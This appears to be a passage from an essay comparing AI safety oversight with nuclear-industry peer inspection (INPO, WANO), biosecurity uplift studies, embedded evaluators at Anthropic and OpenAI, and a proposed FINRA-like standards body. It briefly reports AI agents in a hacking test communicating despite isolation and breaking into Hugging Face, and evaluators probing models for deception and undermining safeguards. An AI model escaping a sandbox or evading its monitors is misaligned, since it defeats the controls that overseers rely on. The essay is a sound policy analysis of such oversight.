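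When Anthropic announced a further partnership with the Energy Department in December 2025, it cited the classifier as an example of successful joint work. Two months later the company and the government were in dispute because Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, as Fortune (2026) reported. At the time, Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory with nearly 10,000 employees, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

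An NNSA spokesperson said in Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. The result does not appear to be public, and neither side seems to have announced further work on the classifier. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's separate decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

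Anthropic can presumably keep running the classifier without the agency, but it can't repeat the secret tests on newer models. A dispute about military contracts may therefore have ended a safety check that no private company can replace.

### Testing whether AI helps novices in biology

Specialists who test models for biological risk often start by giving them written exams. Virologists write the questions, which cover problems that come up in laboratory work. A high mark shows that the model has the knowledge, but much laboratory skill, such as noticing that a dish of cells looks unhealthy, is practical and hard to put into words. Researchers therefore also run uplift studies, in which some novices get an AI model and others get only the internet. The "uplift" is the difference between the two groups' results.

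Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured how much AI helped novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks related to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had also completed four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. About 90 per cent of the participants said they had little difficulty getting the information they wanted, despite the models' safeguards.

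The results were much less dramatic when novices did the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together imitate the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI, and registered their plan in advance so that they couldn't choose a flattering analysis. Most earlier laboratory studies were short or had ten or fewer participants.

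Four of the 77 novices with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but each difference could have been due to chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely.

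Both studies can be right, because a model can answer a novice's questions but can't do the laboratory work for them. The laboratory trial is also weaker evidence of safety than it first seems, because so few people in either group finished that it could have missed a substantial effect. It tested models from mid-2025, and companies now release models faster than anyone can organise a trial with 150 people, so a reassuring result is usually about models that people no longer use.

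By September 2026 some biosecurity experts were more worried. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, noted that scientists had recently used AI to produce new viruses, and called for several layers of defence before AI-designed weapons became a proven danger. A Google DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that information for making a vaccine can also help "create a bioweapon". The paper also quoted a safety expert who feared a "Mythos" moment for biology, a leap like the one Anthropic's Mythos model made in hacking. Chivers (2026) summarised both remarks in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*.

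Experts in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) saw limits to what AI companies could do to prepare for misuse. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs, had described how AI could also help prevent, detect and respond to biological threats.

Many other scientists thought existing safeguards were enough, according to the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina wrote in an article republished by Portside as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that she didn't know whether warnings about AI wiping out humanity were accurate or hype, and that the truth was probably in the middle.

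### Knowing a hazard and running a hazardous operation

Six days after Hassabis spoke in Dublin, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* that Google DeepMind was recruiting physicists and nuclear engineers. The company wanted people familiar with subjects such as arms control and the upkeep of nuclear weapons, who would test whether its models could help someone make a weapon. They would test the models on related unclassified science. The job does not involve running anything safely, so the hiring does not seem to be a response to Hassabis's speech. The salary was $174,000 to $252,000, plus a 15 per cent bonus.

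Google DeepMind also advertised for a nuclear engineer on a two-year contract to write safety tests, work it described as "akin to writing exams". A job board on the Effective Altruism website has listed openings at the company for virologists and for someone to lead its work on how attackers might use chemical, biological or nuclear materials.

The eleven founding members of Anthropic's outside advisory council on national security include former leaders of the Energy Department (Anthropic, 2025), but the council's job is to find uses for AI in national security and to strengthen ties with government. In November 2024 the US government's AI safety institute formed a taskforce with the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories to test models for dangers to national security, including nuclear and biological ones.

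These specialists have hazard knowledge, meaning they understand what a weapon or pathogen can do and what someone would need to make it. Safety engineering is a separate skill, which involves designing and running an operation so that mistakes and broken equipment don't lead to disaster. A weapons physicist can judge whether a model's answer would help a bomb-maker, but may never have had to decide whether a tired night shift should keep a machine running. A reactor control room supervisor may have made such decisions for years and know very little about weapons.

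Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory know as much about plutonium as anyone in the world, but the laboratory has still handled it unsafely. In 2011 technicians there put several plutonium rods side by side to take a photograph, which risked starting a nuclear chain reaction. Two years later the director halted most work in the laboratory's plutonium building because of weaknesses in its safety practice, and some of that work took years to restart.

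No leading AI developer or government AI institute appears to have announced hiring someone for their experience running a nuclear reactor or high-containment laboratory. A few safety engineers from such facilities may have been hired without publicity, since companies seldom announce ordinary hires. According to Constantin, OpenAI's response to Robinson's essay mentioned tighter security, more outside testers and better monitoring, but nobody from the nuclear industry.

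Khlaaf is the clearest exception. She assessed safety-critical software, including software for nuclear power plants, before she led a safety evaluation of Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote computer code. She now criticises the AI industry from outside.

Some people with laboratory experience scorn AI companies' record. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026), a satire by the virologist Angela Rasmussen, retells the year's AI incidents as a series of virus leaks from competing laboratories whose owners boast about how dangerous their viruses are. She adds that real virologists answer to their institutions and to several levels of government, and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks. The SARS infections in Beijing suggest that she is too generous to virologists. But a virologist who lets a pathogen out has usually broken an established rule,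 whereas AI companies had few such rules.

### Whether the skills would carry over

An experienced reactor operator would probably notice how much AI companies leave to the judgement of whoever is on call. An American reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which list the safety equipment that has to work and what operators must do if it doesn't. If one of two emergency diesel generators fails, for example, they typically have 72 hours to repair it before they must start shutting the reactor down. The people on shift don't have to weigh the cost of stopping against the risk of carrying on, because others settled that in advance, without time pressure.

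OpenAI's staff had no such help on 27 June, when they advised that a hacking test could continue even though its agents were exchanging messages. A rule to stop the test if supposedly isolated agents made any contact with each other might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

A biosafety officer would bring the habit of checking that a precaution works before anyone relies on it. After the Beijing outbreak, that meant proving that a chemical had killed a virus before a sample left the secure room. At Anthropic, it could have meant sending a forbidden question through each contractor platform every week to see whether the filters blocked it. The company would then have learned that the filters were off within days instead of after nearly a year.

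Critics of such hiring can answer that this expertise is specific to one hazard, and that an engineer learns little about frontier models from knowing reactors well. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) note in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that safeguards against biological misuse are hard to build when nobody knows how some AI systems will act. Zaremba (2026) describes a similar problem with Chinese plans to have AI control reactors in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*, since nuclear safety requires transparency that today's language models lack. A computer security specialist is also much more likely than someone from a power station to spot the kinds of weakness that let AI agents escape in 2026.

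The objection is right about the model itself, but nuclear engineers have dealt with software they couldn't fully trust. Sizewell B, a British reactor that started up in 1995, has a computer system of roughly 100,000 lines of code that shuts it down in an emergency. Its designers could not show that the software was reliable enough to be the only protection against the more frequent faults, so they added a second shutdown system that uses no software. The code was fixed and written entirely by people, which made it far easier to check than a frontier model. But the designers' solution didn't depend on understanding the software completely, because they limited how much they relied on it and backed it up with a simpler system.

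Medicine offers better evidence on whether safety practices can move between fields, because surgeons borrowed the checklist partly from aviation. In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when eight hospitals around the world adopted one. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had told them to report how often they used checklists. Deaths there fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could have been chance. The first study had no control group, so it may have overstated the benefit. Another common explanation for the smaller fall in Ontario is that many staff ticked the boxes without changing how they worked.

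An AI company could easily repeat Ontario's experience by hiring a nuclear veteran to write procedures that researchers then ignore. The hire would probably achieve more with the authority to stop a test and a job alongside the security engineers who know the sandbox. Such people should be easier to find than weapons experts, because most of what they know isn't secret and a company doesn't need a government's permission to employ them.

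## Reactor operators that inspect one another

American reactor operators can borrow experienced staff from one another, whereas an AI company that wants people who have run something dangerous has to recruit them. About every two years, each nuclear power station has a peer inspection, in which a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends roughly two weeks watching people work and looking for weaknesses in the station's safety practice. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body in Atlanta that the operators fund and govern, organises the inspections.

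AI companies have nothing quite like INPO. The closest arrangements date from late 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises for weeks or months at a time.

### Founded after two accidents

Utility executives began planning INPO within weeks of the accident at Three Mile Island. Its directors later told the NRC that by April and May 1979 many of them saw the need for a way to "help each other focus on safety". That October the Kemeny Commission, the official inquiry into the accident, criticised the industry for assuming that a plant was safe if it met the regulations, and recommended that operators set and police their own standards of excellence.

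By then the utilities had already incorporated INPO, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*, although it did not formally open until December. The commission's criticism therefore strengthened a plan the industry had already made, perhaps partly to avoid stricter government control. Zack Pate, who became INPO's president in 1984, described four original programmes: inspecting plants, training and accrediting staff, passing on news of faults, and sending help to plants that needed it.

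Soviet reactor operators had no equivalent. On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test. The operators were running it at very low power with most of the control rods withdrawn. When they pressed the shutdown button, the rods began to enter the core, but their graphite sections briefly sped up the reaction near the bottom, and the power surged. Engineers had seen the same effect in 1983 at Ignalina, a Lithuanian plant of similar design. Nobody had corrected the flaw or made sure the staff at Chernobyl understood it.

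About 30 workers and firefighters died within months of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people that year. The accident also hurt operators whose reactors had a different design. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and their country closed its plants. In May 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), largely on INPO's model. According to WANO's web page *our history*, it has more than 120 members with over 430 reactors, and regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo.

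WANO's inspections were voluntary at first. Before Fukushima, its inspectors paid little attention to plant design and to preparation for severe accidents, so they were unlikely to notice if a plant's sea defences were too low. After the accident, WANO's members agreed to be inspected at least every four years and widened the scope of the inspections.

### Inspections, ratings and pressure

An INPO team usually has about 20 people, including some on loan from other plants. They watch shifts in the control room, follow maintenance crews, read records and interview staff. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, explains that inspectors write up any serious shortcoming as an "area for improvement". The plant's managers reply with a plan, and the next team checks whether they carried it out. Between visits, INPO collects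 data on equipment, output and faults, which companies can use to compare their reactors with the rest of the industry.

INPO also rates each plant, with 1 the best rating. The electricians' union IBEW reported that Arkansas Nuclear One improved from a 3 out of 4 to a 1 in two years. INPO keeps its ratings and inspection reports confidential, so the public seldom hears of such changes. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. The secrecy makes staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it also prevents people who live near a plant from learning what the inspectors think of it.

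INPO has no legal power to fine a company or shut a reactor, so it relies on pressure from utility executives, insurers and the NRC. Once a year its president has shown each company's ratings to a gathering of utility chief executives, who dislike ranking last in front of their peers. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, has required INPO membership and charged less to insure plants with good ratings. A utility that ignores INPO may also have to deal with the NRC.

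INPO's board consists of executives from the companies it inspects. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* lists 12 chief executives and 2 presidents of utilities. People who know the industry say INPO's inspections are tougher than the government's, even though this arrangement could easily have made INPO lenient. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, calling INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has been using the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer NRC inspections, which gives him a reason to praise INPO.

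### Hostages of each other

The political scientist Joseph Rees interviewed more than a hundred people for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his study of why companies would submit to inspection by other operators. He concluded that an accident at any plant threatened every operator. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had other reactors by the same manufacturer shut down for changes and stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year. Utilities with good safety records lost money because of another company's mistake in Pennsylvania. Well-run companies therefore had a financial reason to care how the worst-run company trained its staff.

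American liability law reinforced this. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million of damage to the public. If the damage exceeds that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns. A company with three reactors could owe roughly $474 million for an accident at another company's plant.

The contribution was only $5 million per reactor in 1979, and no operator has ever had to pay it. Claims from Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, well within the limit of ordinary insurance. The fear that the public and the NRC would turn against all reactors probably motivated operators more than the shared cost did.

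The utilities also risked little by co-operating. Most had a monopoly in their own region, so a company in Ohio lost no customers by telling a company in Georgia how to stop a valve from sticking.

### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

INPO kept finding poor management when it inspected Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, during the 1980s. INPO's leaders pressed executives at the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, to act. The executives promised improvements, but little changed.

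In March 1987 someone told the NRC that operators at Peach Bottom were sleeping in the control room. Investigators found that this had been going on for at least five months, especially at night, and that shift supervisors knew. Some operators had also played video games on duty. On 31 March the NRC ordered the company to shut down the reactors.

Philadelphia Electric then had to buy electricity to replace the plant's output, and it needed the NRC's approval to restart. INPO's criticism finally had an effect. INPO rejected the company's recovery plan because it dealt mainly with staff at the plant and too little with the executives above them. In January 1988 Pate wrote to the company that Peach Bottom was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The chief executive and the president left within months. The NRC also fined the company $1.25 million, and the reactors did not restart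 until 1989.

INPO understood the plant's management problem years before the NRC acted on it, but only the NRC could make ignoring it expensive. Philadelphia Electric could probably have gone on promising improvements under a weaker NRC. The company might also have restarted the plant with better-behaved operators and the same executives if INPO had not existed.

It also took a tip-off to expose the sleeping. Operators behave better when 20 visitors are watching, and the NRC's own inspectors had missed it too, even though they had an office at the plant.

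### How much INPO improved safety

American reactors have run much better since 1979. In 1980 they produced about 56 per cent of the electricity they would have produced at full power all year, compared with 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Each of these shutdowns is an initiating event, which means an accident could develop from it.

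Camacho cites a 1998 modelling study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But nearly every American operator belonged to INPO from the start, so there was no similar group of plants outside it for comparison. The NRC tightened its rules in the same years, and utilities closed some of their worst reactors.

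The timing suggests that INPO deserves more credit for the fall in shutdowns than for the rise in output. Shutdowns fell mostly in the 1980s, when INPO was setting targets for reducing them, but output rose mostly in the 1990s and later, as states opened electricity markets to competition and a few companies bought many plants. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that these changes raised output by about 10 per cent.

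The lack of a comparable US reactor accident since INPO's founding, which its supporters often cite, is weaker evidence of its success than it sounds. American reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island. If they had only just met the benchmark of one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of no accident in that time would still have been about 64 per cent.

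There have also been serious lapses. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, found that acid from the cooling water had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The corrosion had gone on for years without INPO or the NRC catching it. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the American watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that operators of at least 62 plants had not made, some of which the NRC had treated as settled since 1978. POGO blamed the NRC, but INPO's inspectors had also been visiting those plants for years. INPO very probably made American reactors safer, but nobody can say by how much.

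### Evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their safeguards. The agreement resembles INPO's programme for passing on news of faults, but the forum was not set up to inspect or rate its members.

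OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to peer inspection in the summer of 2025, when each tested the other's models and published the results. Anthropic's staff reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than one of their own models, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. But the companies tested finished models, not how each other ran tests or responded to alarms, which is what went wrong in July 2026.

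A neutral body can see more of a company's work than a competitor can. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes how METR, starting in February 2026, assessed the AI agents that four rivals, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR could therefore compare the four companies, as INPO compares plants, without any of them seeing the others' secrets.

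In October Anthropic went further, announcing "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Sam Altman had promised something similar at OpenAI in September, but the agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower.

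Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project on whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own safeguards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks spent checking the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run that rewards a model for completing tasks. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes all four choices but thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work.

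| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish | Who can hold material back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Information that members choose to share; no inspections | Publishes general guidance | Members keep what they share confidential |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | METR publishes its findings | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls in them |
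| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people; selected models, training records and approved employees | Two reports | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions, test records and monitoring records from one training run | METR publishes independently | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
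| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and past records | One report, on released models only | OpenAI can request redactions; the agreement bars results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Some findings, as the work goes on | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

These evaluators resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, who work on site at every American nuclear plant, more than INPO's visiting teams. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners. But NRC inspectors and bank examiners work for agencies that can penalize violations, while METR and Apollo Research can only report what they find to the company and, within limits, to the public.

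The limits have already mattered. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states its main conclusions about risk freely but says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. Anthropic removed nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR staff wrote under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. That review drew only on a report Anthropic had written. Evaluators with deeper access see more secrets, so a company has more to redact.

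INPO keeps its findings from the public so that operators can be frank with one another, and the whole industry still learns from those findings. Anthropic redacts information mainly because competitors would also read whatever it made public, so OpenAI may learn nothing from a redacted finding about Anthropic.

Access to employees is another weak point. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied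 that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

The person who reported the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom did not need the company's approval to speak to the NRC. An OpenAI employee who noticed a colleague dismissing alerts would find it harder to tell an assessor. Transluce can at least bypass OpenAI's management by taking disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full report.

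Anthropic and OpenAI also differ in how they support outside scrutiny. Transluce is accepting computing power, equipment and workspace from OpenAI, but no money. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. A firm with that much business at stake may be reluctant to write a damning report. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, and says it would prefer pooled or government money. INPO has run on pooled money from its members' dues since it opened.

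### Competition and secrets

American utilities rarely competed for customers in 1979, while AI companies compete for customers, staff and investors. But competition alone doesn't rule out peer inspection. When states opened their electricity markets in the late 1990s, nearly half of American reactors began selling power competitively, and INPO kept inspecting them. In 2014, the economist Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with those still under traditional regulation and found no sign that their safety had got worse.

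Safety and profit largely coincide in a power station. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so learning to avoid shutdowns pays for itself. But an AI company may gain nothing in the short run from a stronger sandbox, and the improvements OpenAI made after the Hugging Face break-in slowed its research.

Secrecy is the harder problem, because an AI company's training methods distinguish its product, and an engineer on loan from a rival would learn them by looking around. Reactor operators all sell the same electricity, and most bought their reactors from a few manufacturers. But the incidents of 2026 involved open internet connections, shared services and alarms that staff misread, and AI companies could let a joint team inspect those without revealing how they train their models. For work that touches on training, a neutral body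 like METR is a better choice than a competitor's staff, although its people may never have run a frontier company's systems.

New reactor companies offer more recent evidence of how Silicon Valley responds to peer inspection. Nine start-ups were taking part in a US government programme to get new reactors running by July 2026, and in April Camacho found that only one belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo, which Sam Altman has backed, hoped to join. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. Many of these companies had never built a reactor and had not seen how INPO's advice could save them money. AI companies are in a similar position, with even less evidence that inspections would save more than they cost.

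### Would one AI accident hurt them all?

Some events in 2026 suggest that one AI company's failure can affect the others. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records and led members of Congress to propose a law covering every large developer. In September a House committee questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about loss of control. Anthropic then signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presented its four agreements as part of its commitments under the accord.

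But a customer who loses trust in one AI company can switch to another within a day, which electricity customers could not do so easily in 1979, so a rival may gain from a modest incident. If a disaster killed many people, governments would probably restrict all frontier models, just as the NRC acted against reactors whose operators had done nothing wrong. Even then, developers in other countries might escape the restrictions and win business. AI companies are therefore most likely to share the damage from the worst accidents, but they may see the everyday failures that inspectors could correct as a rival's problem.

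A shared insurance pool could bring those interests closer. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that five developers agree to split the cost of any serious accident equally. Each believes that every other company has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing $10 billion of damage. Its share of one accident would be $2 billion, so it would expect to pay an average of 0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million a year for each rival's accidents, or $80 million for all four. If inspections would halve the rivals' risk, they would be worth up to $40 million a year to that company, even if its own safety were already perfect.

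The pool also gives each company less reason to be careful. A company with the same 1 per cent risk would expect to lose $100 million a year from its own accidents if it paid for them alone, but only $20 million if it split the cost. Reactor operators have the same incentive, but an operator that has a meltdown also loses a reactor worth billions, as the owner of Three Mile Island did. An AI company may still have its model after an accident. An AI pool would therefore need to make each company pay a large deductible and raise premiums for companies that failed inspections.

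Commercial insurers are unlikely to create such a pool on their own. In 2025 several asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies, which makes sense when nobody has reliable accident rates. Congress could require developers to join a pool, as it requires reactor operators to share the cost of accidents.

Large customers could apply similar pressure sooner. If banks, hospitals and government departments bought frontier models only from companies that accepted joint inspections, a company that refused would lose revenue, and nobody would have to calculate the odds of a catastrophe. But the customers would need to see at least a summary of the results, which INPO has never had to publish.

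## The standards body Hassabis proposed in July 2026

Three months before the Dublin summit, Hassabis published a plan for an American body that would test frontier models before their release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, much as reactor operators chose to join INPO, but the US government could later bar any model that failed the tests from the American market. He modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms, with funding from those firms and under government supervision.

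### The plan

On 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the industry provide most of the body's funding. The body would need a lot of money because testing frontier models takes expensive computing power and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. It would write the tests, and federal agencies and national laboratories would help run those related to national security.

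A model would count as "Frontier-class" if it scored above certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability). Its developer would share it with the body up to 30 days before release. Examiners would measure its abilities in hacking, biology and other dangerous fields, and look for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. They would update the tests perhaps every quarter. In time they would also write tests that developers had never seen, so nobody could train a model to pass them.

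Hassabis wants the tests to become compulsory soon after they prove reliable. Frontier models would then have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the United States, including foreign models and those with published weights. Weaker models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. If the dangers grew, the body could co-ordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

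In the essay, Hassabis asks for independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, but he doesn't give them a majority. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that he went further in an interview, where he envisaged a mostly independent board that would include winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

The 30 days are also a maximum ("up to"), so a company could hand over a model two days before release and still comply. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, gives the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stricter rule. Even a full month is short compared with Apollo Research's project at OpenAI, which took four months.

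### The restrictions on Anthropic in June

Hassabis told Axios that Washington's treatment of Anthropic the month before had been "a bit of a wake-up call". Until that spring the Trump administration had mostly left AI companies alone. On 2 June the president signed an executive order that recommended, but did not require, that they co-operate with the government, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). The same month, the government froze Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models overnight using an export-control order, which restricts who may receive sensitive technology.

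Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, and no rules set out what it had to prove. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public in early July, after tests with the Commerce Department.

The episode is a good argument for some kind of standing body. A company can't prepare for a test that officials improvise, and outsiders can't judge whether the officials were right. The episode also gave Google DeepMind a commercial reason to want fixed rules, since its own models could have been next. The government's existing testing centre, at the Commerce Department, was in no position to provide them. Kahn reports that its director resigned in July after about three months in the job, and that the administration had replaced its first choice because he had once worked for Anthropic.

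Hassabis was already calling AI-driven hacking risks "warning shots" in his July essay, but he can't have meant the Hugging Face break-in, which became public two days later.

### From July to December

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the essay. So did David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation. Three days after publication, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises FINRA, would have supervised the new body too.

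The government's role was then dropped. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies meant to go ahead without government oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the White House had drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support inside the administration.

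The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but nobody has explained how it would enforce those standards.

Hassabis had told Axios that he wanted the body working "before year-end". By September the companies were aiming to open it at the end of the year or in early 2027, and they do not appear to have announced a launch by early December. If the body opens in the form they described, it will have no power to keep a model off the market.

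The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, is trying another route. It proposed annual independent examinations of companies' AI safeguards, with public reports, in a press release published in Traders Magazine as *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). Like FINRA, American stock exchanges write rules under SEC supervision, so the proposed rules would have legal backing if the SEC approved them. But they would bind only companies that choose to list on the exchange.

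### How FINRA works

Almost every firm that sells shares or bonds to the American public must by law belong to FINRA. FINRA (2026) writes rules for these firms, examines them, registers their brokers and punishes violations. It can fine a firm or expel it, and expulsion usually puts the firm out of business. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, and a firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a court.

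FINRA's authority comes from the SEC, as Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) points out. This is the main difference from INPO, which could only embarrass the owner of Peach Bottom until the NRC shut the plant. FINRA gets most of its money from member fees and keeps fines separate from its operating budget, so it has less reason to punish firms in order to pay its staff.

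The US Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give a private body. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the decision. An AI standards body that could ban a model would probably need a similar review by a public agency, which could easily take more than 30 days. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) introduces a paper on this problem by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law. Frazier thinks existing government systems can neither detect the risks of frontier models nor judge the companies' safeguards, which is why people keep proposing to delegate the work.

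### FINRA's record

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), both ran the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. Dealers then quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares, dealers almost never used odd eighths such as 1/8 or 3/8. The gap between their buying and selling prices was therefore at least a quarter of a dollar, which investors paid. Two outsiders had found, from price data, what looked like collusion across the market, and the industry's own regulator had not stopped it.

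In 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had failed to oversee Nasdaq properly and that dealers had gained undue influence over its regulatory work. It imposed 14 requirements, including strong public representation in the NASD's governance. Members of the public have since outnumbered industry representatives on its board.

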